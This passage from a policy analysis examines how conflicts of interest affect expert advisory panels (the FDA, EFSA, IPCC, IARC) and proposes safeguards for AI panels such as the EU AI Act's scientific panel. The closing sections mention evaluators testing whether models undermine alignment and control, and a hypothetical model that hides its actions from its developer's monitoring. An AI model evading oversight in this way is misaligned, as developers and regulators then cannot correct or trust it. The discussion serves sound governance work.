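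The advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest gave more inflated advice than those who didn't. The people they advised made some allowance for the conflict, but too little.

A made-up example shows how disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the person being advised worse off. The person has to guess how much money is in a jar that holds $15. An adviser who hasn't disclosed the conflict suggests $18, and the person guesses $18. An adviser who has disclosed it suggests $23. The person subtracts $3 to be safe and guesses $20, which is further from the true amount than the $18 guess made without disclosure.

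Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to exaggerate because the person they advise has had fair warning. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect that person to discount the advice, so they inflate it to compensate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

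Disclosure can also pressure the person receiving advice to follow it. In later experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. They felt less pressure when they could decide away from the adviser.

In other experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest instead reduced advisers' bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three sets of these experiments. Koch and Schmidt found the reduction when advisers had reputations to protect and people learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found it when people could punish bad advice, and Sah found it among advisers who were following the medical norm of putting patients first.

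Cain and Banker reply that disclosure worked in these experiments because the advisers were plainly lying. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave a figure outside it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, whenever the investor asked for sanctions, the system automatically punished an adviser who had given bad advice. Real advisers are seldom so easy to catch, and most believe what they say. Cain helped run the original experiment and so has a stake in defending it, but anyone can check these differences in design.

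In a later coin-jar experiment, advisers had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Experts advise on AI under conditions closer to those in which disclosure backfired. Nobody can quickly check a judgement that safeguards are falling behind, whereas an experimenter can count the coins in a jar. If an expert understates a risk, the expert and everyone else may never find out.

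Panels differ from the coin-jar experiments in ways that should help. A member of the EU panel declares interests to officials who can restrict the member's work, whereas advisers in the experiments disclosed theirs to strangers who had to guess how much to discount the advice. Colleagues also revise what the member writes. And a declaration probably has a weaker licensing effect on a vote months later than on one a minute later, although none of these experiments tested that.

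The experiments are therefore a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, as the UN panel seems to do, though they give little reason to keep interests secret. Cain and Banker think the most serious risk may be that organisations which require disclosure will make less effort to reduce conflicts of interest.

### What the FDA gained and lost by cutting conflicts

Before the FDA tried to reduce conflicts of interest among its advisers, it asked a consultancy whether the agency could find replacements for those with conflicts. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) studied 124 members at 16 meetings. It scored each member's expertise from 0 to 1, using years of experience, number of publications and how often other researchers cited them. The 32 members who needed a waiver (permission to take part despite a conflict)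 averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31. A typical member would need about 260 more publications to raise their score by that difference.

The expertise score measures how long and how visibly people have worked, which may have little to do with whether they give good advice. Among members with waivers, the score was unrelated to the size of their financial interests, so the FDA could have refused waivers to those with the largest interests without losing its most distinguished advisers.

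Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people to replace 17 members who had waivers. They found 70 candidates whose expertise seemed high enough, but many of them would have needed waivers too. The researchers called the idea of a panel without conflicts "speculative" and warned that the search could delay decisions on public health. But they did not contact the candidates to ask about their interests or whether they would serve.

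The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more hopeful in 2008. FDA officials told its auditors that word of mouth was their best way of finding advisers, but the auditors thought wider outreach might have made it easier to recruit people without conflicts. An agency that asks its current advisers to suggest names will keep hearing about the same few people. Lurie and colleagues had also found that seven of the 16 drug committees kept conflicts to 20% of appearances or fewer, so some fields evidently had enough people to choose from.

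In 2007, Congress capped the number of waivers the FDA could grant, and in 2012 it removed the cap. Two studies reviewed in GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) found that waivers became less common while the cap was in force. Waivers stayed rare afterwards. From 2015 to 2024, the yearly number of waivers never reached 4% of the number of participants.

Cooper and Golec found that the average expertise of committee members fell sharply after Congress in effect excluded people with conflicts. Members also became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what most critics of industry influence would have expected. The two results may be linked, since specialists who know a type of drug well may be better at spotting its faults, but other things could have changed at the same time.

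If the same happened on an AI panel, a strict rule could make its members easier to persuade. A generalist might accept a company's safety test even though a former employee would have found flaws in it.

Conflicts of interest have also become less common on the committees that advise on vaccines. In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025) compared two of these committees between 2000 and 2024. On the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the share of members reporting a conflict fell from 43% to 5%. On the FDA's committee, it fell from 11% to below 4%, and in ten of those years no member reported one. The researchers suggest that the cap on waivers and closer public scrutiny may have helped. However, the cap applied only to the FDA, and the larger fall was at the CDC, so scrutiny may have contributed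 more.

The CDC's vaccine committee had few conflicts of interest, but this did not protect it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that 97% of its members had conflicts, citing a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. KFF (2025), a health policy organisation, reported that he dismissed all the members on 9 June 2025. A low rate of conflicts helps a panel's defenders answer such charges, but it can't stop a government that has already decided to dismiss the panel.

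### Ties that moved out of sight

Rules on direct payments can fail to cover indirect ties. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who seldom take money directly from drug companies. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, a representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from companies. At 11% of the meetings, the donor was the sponsor of the drug under review.

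The representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting. The question about such ties on the FDA's form appears under the heading "Other Involvements" and takes up about 2% of the form. The EU panel's form has a similar catch-all at the end.

Companies can also pay advisers after a panel meets. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an investigation that found that 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals received money from drug companies, apparently after giving their advice. Some of the money was probably for ordinary research, and a later payment doesn't prove that anyone expected it when the adviser served. But a disclosure form signed before the meeting could not have revealed it. None of the three AI panels has published a rule about what members may do after they leave.

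A rule may also fail because nobody enforces it. Many medical bodies that issue treatment guidelines have conflict-of-interest policies for the committees that write them. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covers 41 organisations that required most of a committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued at least one guideline in which most committee members disclosed ties to industry. These disclosures were printed in the guidelines, so anyone at those organisations could have seen them.

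### Food safety, climate and engineered crops

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides, additives and other risks in food, changed its independence rules after years of outside pressure. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined EFSA and three other EU agencies and concluded that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately. The European Parliament delayed approval of EFSA's accounts the same year, partly over this issue. *Unhappy Meal* (2013), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that almost 60% of the experts on EFSA's panels had ties to industry. The group's follow-up report, *Recruitment Errors* (2017), put the figure at 46%.

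EFSA and the campaigners disagreed about what to count as a conflict of interest. The campaigners included ties to any company that EFSA's work could affect. EFSA counted only ties relevant to the subject of the expert's own panel, so it could find no conflict in the same declaration. The same disagreement could easily arise over the EU's AI panel, whose subject is broad enough to include almost every interest in the industry.

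In June 2017 EFSA adopted a stricter policy. Experts who had worked for or advised companies in their panel's field had to wait two years before joining, and company money could make up no more than 25% of an expert's research budget. The EU panel on AI has neither a waiting period nor a limit on grants. EFSA filled its panels under the new policy the following year, so it found enough eligible experts, though some of them could still have had company grants. The campaigners' figures count ties and don't measure the quality of the advice, so they can't be used to judge whether the panels lost expertise.

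The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) worked for more than 20 years without a conflict-of-interest policy for its authors. Critics then found a serious error about Himalayan glaciers in one of its reports and questioned its chair's links to business. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy. The IPCC adopted one in 2011.

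The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from an opinion. A scientist who holds a strong view about climate change but would not gain personally from it has no conflict. This distinction is useful in AI, where many of the best-known researchers have publicly said how dangerous they think the technology is.

The IPCC's policy is to manage ties without excluding people for working in the industry. Scientists from ExxonMobil and Saudi Aramco were lead authors on its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, so the panel probably lost little expertise because of the policy. Because the declarations are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many authors the panel turned away or what it asked the others to give up.

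In May 2016, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a disputed report on genetically engineered crops. Its committee of 20 experts found no good evidence that the crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Krimsky and Schwab (2017) searched patents and publications and reported in the journal *PLOS ONE* that six of the 20 had financial conflicts, such as patents or research funding from companies, none of which the report had disclosed.

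The National Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy and that the critics had substituted their own idea of a conflict. Both sides could have been right about the facts, because a member can comply with the policy and still hold a patent that a reader finds after publication and sees as an obvious conflict. Krimsky and Schwab did not show that the six members had changed the report's conclusion, and many other scientific bodies had reached much the same one. The National Academies could have avoided most of the argument by printing the patents and grants in the report with a sentence on why they did not matter, and the Safety Report could do the same.

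### How far drug votes resemble advice on AI

An FDA committee votes yes or no on one company's product, and the only AI panel task much like that is the EU panel's qualified alert. If six of that panel's 60 members had ties only to the company concerned, and those ties made each of them ten percentage points less likely to support the alert, it would lose 0.6 votes on average. That would rarely change the outcome unless the panel was almost evenly split. A member could have far more influence by drafting the alert or by persuading colleagues not to start one.

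Experts on the UN panel and the Safety Report decide which studies to trust and how firmly to state a risk, but they don't vote on products. Kanter and Mankowitz note that even the FDA considers a member's contribution to the discussion more important than the vote, and none of the voting studies measures that contribution. The small effects those studies found therefore offer little reassurance about bodies that only summarise research.

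Medical guidelines are a closer match, since they are also advice based on a body of research. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review in which guidelines were 26% more likely to make favourable recommendations when there were conflicts of interest. The margin of error runs from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, so it is quite possible that the effect is large enough to worry about, or that there is no effect.

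The drug studies provide even less evidence about people with a great deal of money at stake. Of the 246 investments that Ackerley and colleagues counted at product meetings, only two were worth more than $100,000, and only six of the 950 interests were jobs held by a member or a spouse. Early employees of a successful AI company may own shares worth many times $100,000. The UN panel has members who work for Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, while the FDA doesn't allow the industry representatives on its committees to vote. The FDA has kept nearly all such people from voting, so there is almost no evidence on how they vote.

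The loss of expertise probably does carry over to AI, and could be greater there. The FDA could recruit from the doctors and professors of a large country and still found that many of the best-qualified had conflicts. McComas and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, call this the "shared pool" dilemma, because government and industry want the same people. Many of the FDA advisers they surveyed were more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. Those advisers had an interest in saying so, but Cooper and Golec's results suggest that they had a point. The pool of people who can test an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities is much smaller than the pool available to the FDA.

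## Ways to use experts who have ties

A rule that excludes everyone with an industry tie can deprive a panel of expertise, as the US drug committees found. But a panel can learn from an expert without giving that expert a vote, and several scientific bodies already work this way. Others let some people with ties join under certain conditions. The right approach for an AI panel depends partly on whether anyone can manage a conflict of interest at all.

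### Eliminating, balancing or managing conflicts

The EU AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest, but ICCL told the Commission in a 2024 letter that managing them would be impossible when AI companies had invested so heavily in academia and think tanks. The letter quotes David Michaels, who led the US workplace-safety regulator for longer than anyone else: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL also warned that providers would successfully challenge the panel's decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited the Hopveus judgment, issued six months earlier.

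Zenner accepts some members with industry ties if enough others have none and the panel as a whole is impartial. The outside testers Zenner most wanted on the panel are among the most likely to have such ties. IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, takes a similar view of its own study panels. It points out that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, and that a position that looks like a conflict may also give a member insight the panel needs.

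Tucker and colleagues, writing about the UN panel, think disclosure alone is not enough and would also control what members with ties do. They want an itemised declaration from every member, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, recusal rules, balanced writing teams and pooled funding.

A candidate for a panel might run an organisation that tests models inside OpenAI. ICCL would keep this person off the panel. Zenner would probably welcome them if enough of the other panel members had no ties. Tucker and colleagues would publish the tie and let the committee decide which discussions the person should leave.

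The disagreement is partly about whether a tie makes an expert friendlier to the whole industry or mainly affects their view of one company. Recusal can't fix a bias toward the whole industry. The studies of drug committees are consistent with both explanations. Zenner's approach has a different weakness, which is that a majority without ties helps little if they all defer to the one colleague who understands the test.

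### Specialists who inform but do not vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses whether chemicals, jobs and other exposures can cause cancer. It has a separate category, "invited specialists", for people who have critical knowledge but also a conflict of interest serious enough to keep them out of the evaluation (IARC, 2019).

Invited specialists may join the discussion and help write the section on exposure, which covers, for example, who comes into contact with a chemical and in what amounts. They may not draft anything that describes or interprets the cancer data, chair a meeting or take part in the evaluation. IARC invites only a few, when the working group needs their help.

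Everyone declares their interests before IARC invites them. About two months before the meeting, the agency publishes all the names with a summary of those interests, so that outsiders can report anything missing. Participants update their forms when the meeting opens.

IARC also guards against scientists' attachment to their own research. Someone who had no part in a study must write or review its summary, and someone who had no part in it must lead the discussion. The Safety Report could easily adopt this rule. A writer who had designed a well-known safety test could explain how it works, while a colleague judged how far to trust its results.

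Under this arrangement, the working group loses capable authors and needs other members who can follow what the specialists tell them. The American Chemistry Council, an industry trade association, also complains that IARC relegates experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status, as if their employers automatically gave them a conflict of interest. IARC lets observers speak only when the chair invites them. The council has an interest in the matter because it represents companies whose products IARC evaluates, but it is right that an employer's name is a crude measure of bias.

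The main weakness is that a specialist in the room can still persuade people. If the specialist says that a worrying study measured exposure badly, and nobody else knows enough to object, that remark may influence the outcome more than the specialist's vote would. In the EU, this could also be a legal problem, because the Hopveus judgment barred investigators for a rival product from the discussion as well as the vote. On the EU panel, a specialist with a similar conflict should answer questions and leave before the members deliberate.

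### Waivers for people who are hard to replace

According to GAO, the FDA can waive a committee member's conflict of interest if the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict, or if the financial interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect those services. At least 15 days before the meeting, the FDA must publish the type, nature and size of the interest, and the reasons for the waiver.

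In January 2025, for example, a committee considered an injection for leg pain caused by a damaged spinal disc. One member owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. The FDA decided it needed this member's expertise, and noted that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Readers may disagree with that decision, but they can see how the agency reached it, unlike readers of the EU panel's declarations.

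The FDA does not disclose everything about how it handles conflicts of interest. GAO examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members, recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver. It also granted seven "appearance authorizations", which allow someone to take part when a reasonable person might question their impartiality. The agency does not publish these authorizations because federal ethics rules generally prohibit it, so the public could read the reasons for only one of the eight exceptions. In 2019 the FDA also withdrew its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, and had not replaced it by March 2026.

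The US National Academies also make exceptions. Under the law reproduced by the Office of Research Integrity, they should not appoint anyone with a relevant conflict unless the conflict is unavoidable and they promptly disclose it to the public. The National Academies' *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* asks about jobs and consultancies from the past five years, but only current financial conflicts can bar someone. The form exempts research grants that a funder awards on merit, without restrictions on the work or its publication.

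Even POGO (2021), a US watchdog group and harsh critic of the Academies, accepted that they sometimes need exceptions, but it wanted them to justify each one in public. It also wanted to abolish the rule that exempts any financial asset worth less than $15,000.

Waivers lose their value when an agency needs too many. A committee of the National Academies once found that the FDA's definition of a conflict had become so broad that it covered virtually every adviser. The agency therefore had to consider waivers for almost every meeting, which made the system look compromised. But limiting waivers can make seats harder to fill. *Conflict of Interest Reform*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that as many as 24% of FDA committee seats were vacant in the 2012 fiscal year, when Congress's cap on waivers still applied, and suggested that lifting the cap might make it easier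 to fill them.

The European Commission could not use a waiver to admit an OpenAI employee to the EU panel, because the Act itself requires members to be independent of providers. It could, however, publish a few sentences explaining its choice whenever it appoints someone with a lesser interest, such as a large grant. The UN panel needs such explanations more, because the General Assembly in effect granted waivers to employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft by appointing them, and nobody has publicly explained why the panel needed those particular people.

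### A cap on members with ties

During the negotiations over the UN panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a two-level structure. Each working group would have 15 to 20 experts, of whom at most three could have ties to industry or civil society. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would appoint and chair the working groups and write the annual report. Nobody on this committee could currently work for a company or a government, or earn significant consulting fees from one, but former employees could join.

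The second level is the best part of the proposal. Experts with ties would supply detail that the others might lack, and people without current ties would decide how to use it in the main report. A cap is also easy to check once everyone agrees on what counts as a tie.

The UN panel would come close to meeting the cap. Six of its 40 members, or 15%, hold posts at companies that build AI, compared with 20% for three members in a group of 15. But the panel has no separate committee above it, so those six have as much say over the final report as the other members.

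A cap limits how many people with ties can join, but not how much influence each of them has. Morse and colleagues wanted the working groups to decide by consensus, which would let one stubborn member hold up a sentence. One member with a tie is less than 2% of the 60-member EU panel but a third of a drafting team with a rapporteur and two contributors, so a cap should apply to drafting teams as well as to the whole panel.

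### Companies as reviewers and witnesses

Companies can also contribute without joining the panel, as the Safety Report's industry reviewers do. Morse and colleagues proposed an industry council that would comment on the UN panel's draft report. The council could add a footnote only if all its members agreed, which would make it hard for a single company to attach its own defence.

FDA committees hear from people with ties in a similar way. The agency can let a guest speaker with a conflict present evidence without a formal waiver, as long as the speaker acknowledges the interest at the meeting. At the 17 opioid meetings, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their interests, which included consulting fees from drug companies. Members of the public may also speak, and the FDA encourages but does not require them to disclose their interests. Of their 137 presentations, 28 contained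 no statement about interests. Several of the researchers and public interest groups that GAO interviewed worried that drug companies recruit patients to speak and pay representatives to attend.

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the chair of the EU panel may ask the Secretariat to organise a hearing if at least three members want to hear from outside parties. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Hearings are an easy way to obtain companies' knowledge, and nobody has to decide whether a witness is independent, because witnesses don't claim to be independent.

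But witnesses choose what to reveal. IARC has a good rule for the same problem with unpublished research on products such as pesticides. The working group considers such a study only if the public can see enough of it to judge its quality and results and to check for selective reporting. A hearing about an AI model could apply the same standard to a company's safety tests, though the company would probably object that some details were trade secrets or could help attackers.

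### Selling shares and waiting

Marek, the former employee of an AI company, could sell his shares before joining a panel. He would no longer gain if the company did well, although he might still feel loyal to it or resent it.

A panel could also limit the value of the financial interests a member may hold. The FDA (2008), in guidance it later withdrew, generally excluded people whose disqualifying interests, together with those of a spouse and young children, exceeded $50,000, even if it badly needed their expertise. With $80,000 in shares, Marek would have had to sell at least $30,000 worth to be considered for a waiver.

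Selling shares is harder when the company is not listed on a stock exchange, because former employees may need its permission. The company could then keep a well-informed critic off the panel by refusing.

Waiting periods give old loyalties time to fade, but an expert's knowledge also goes out of date during the wait. Under a two-year wait like the European Food Safety Authority's, someone who left an AI developer in December 2024 would become eligible in December 2026, with no inside knowledge of the models developers built that year. A better rule for AI might require a six-month wait before joining a panel and a longer recusal from anything that concerns the former employer.

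The European Commission's call for applicants set no limit on what members do after their term. The EU panel could copy a modest rule from IARC, which says that working group members should not take consulting or other paid work related to the substances under review until the full volume is published. IARC aims to publish it about nine months after the meeting. An EU panel member who helped write an alert about an OpenAI model could agree to take no money from OpenAI or its competitors until the AI Office closes the case.

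A ban on all industry work for a year or two after the term would be stricter, but it would be hardest on younger members, many of whom have no permanent university post to return to. Zenner wanted more members in their 20s and 30s, who actively work on the most advanced AI, and such a ban could discourage them from joining.

### Public money for posts and access

Public money could reduce the number of experts who have ties, but salaries alone would not be enough. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organisation accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator on a public salary would still have a tie to the company if only the company could grant access.

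The Commission can pay for its own evaluators, and the AI Act lets it request access to a model from the provider. Ten full-time evaluators, at an assumed €150,000 each, would cost €1.5 million a year, plus computing. The Commission could also pay panel members for preparing alerts, up to a fixed yearly limit.

Governments that fund evaluators may want them to go easy on a domestic developer, and companies can hire the best evaluators away with higher salaries. Training enough people would also take years, so the EU panel will need help from testers with company ties for some time.

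### An alert about a model that only contracted testers have examined

The EU panel could soon face this problem. The European Commission lists Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, as a member. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced on 16 November that six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them.

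An agreement between OpenAI and Apollo does not necessarily breach the bar on members' own contracts. There is no sign that the panel is preparing an alert about an OpenAI model, and officials may already have placed unannounced limits on what Hobbhahn works on.

Suppose a company has released a new model in the EU, and the only outsiders who have examined it closely work for a testing firm under contract to the company. Two of the firm's employees sit on the EU panel. The firm's public report suggests that the model can hide its actions from the company's monitoring, and several other panel members want to consider a qualified alert.

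If the two testers write the alert and vote on it, people whose employer depends on the company will shape the panel's warning about that company. If they stay out completely, the other 58 members will have only the public report. The best solution is for the panel to hear from the testers, recuse them from the writing and the vote, and get an independent retest.

| Stage | The two testers | Everyone else |
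|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Declare the contract, what it covers and what it stops them from revealing | The Secretariat confirms that they have a conflict and publishes the restrictions |
| Hearing | Explain the tests, answer questions and leave | Members without ties question the testers and the company |
| Records | Take no part | A rapporteur asks for the complete test records |
| Drafting | Correct factual errors in writing, if asked | Members without ties judge the evidence and write the alert |
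| Vote | Recuse themselves | At least 31 of the other 58 members must support the alert |
| Retest | Explain their methods to the new evaluators | Evaluators with no contract repeat the main tests for the Commission |

Existing EU rules allow nearly all of this. The two recusals would do little harm, because 31 votes out of 58 is only 53%. The procedure would also suit people who disagree about conflicts of interest. ICCL would not want the two testers on the panel, but the testers could give the same evidence at the hearing without being members.

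Getting the records is the hardest part. The testers' contract may stop them from answering important questions at the hearing. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so a witness with similar rights could at least tell the panel that there was something they couldn't discuss. The Commission could then demand the information from the company if 20 members authorised the request and the AI Office agreed.

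Even then, only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the company provides. The other members would have to vote largely on what those three tell them. The three therefore need to have no ties to the company or its rivals, and this would be the worst place to make an exception for someone with rare expertise.

Under the AI Act, the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it could send the alert without waiting for the retest, while making clear that the evidence came from testers under contract. If the retest then contradicted their findings, the panel could correct or withdraw the alert.

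### Bias that could remain in the evidence

Even if the testers had no vote, the company would still have influenced what they could find, because it has to agree to what they examine and for how long. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project limited to reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive.

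When testers get access to a model also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants to do the earlier testing and so has an interest in this argument, but the argument is sound. If testers saw only the finished model and found nothing wrong, the panel should not conclude that nothing had gone wrong during training.

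The company may also influence which results become public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant. Suppose testers run ten tests and the model fails three. If the company describes only six of the tests the model passed, readers see no failures in six tests instead of three in ten. The panel should therefore ask for a list of every test, including any the testers abandoned.

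METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, is a useful model for handling evidence that has to stay secret. METR tried to mark every place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence, and disclosed that it had read five passages missing from the public version. Readers still can't check those conclusions, but they know which ones they are taking on trust. The EU panel could mark the claims in an alert the same way.

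Testers have their own incentives, which can bias them for or against the company. A firm that hopes for another contract may interpret unclear results in the company's favour, while a firm known for discovering dangerous behaviour may be too quick to see it. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams apply their own methods. This makes it harder for the company to steer them but does not correct for either bias. A retest by different people would help if they didn't repeat the first team's mistakes.

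The hardest bias to remove is a failure to raise concerns, because the procedure starts with somebody raising one. In this case the testers did so in a public report. If they had decided that the behaviour was not worth mentioning, or if their contract had prevented them from mentioning it, the other members would have had no reason to call a hearing. The panel could reduce this risk by sending the same written questions to the outside testers of every leading model, whether or not anyone was worried. It could ask what they were not allowed to examine, which results they could not publish and whether anything they saw might justify an alert.
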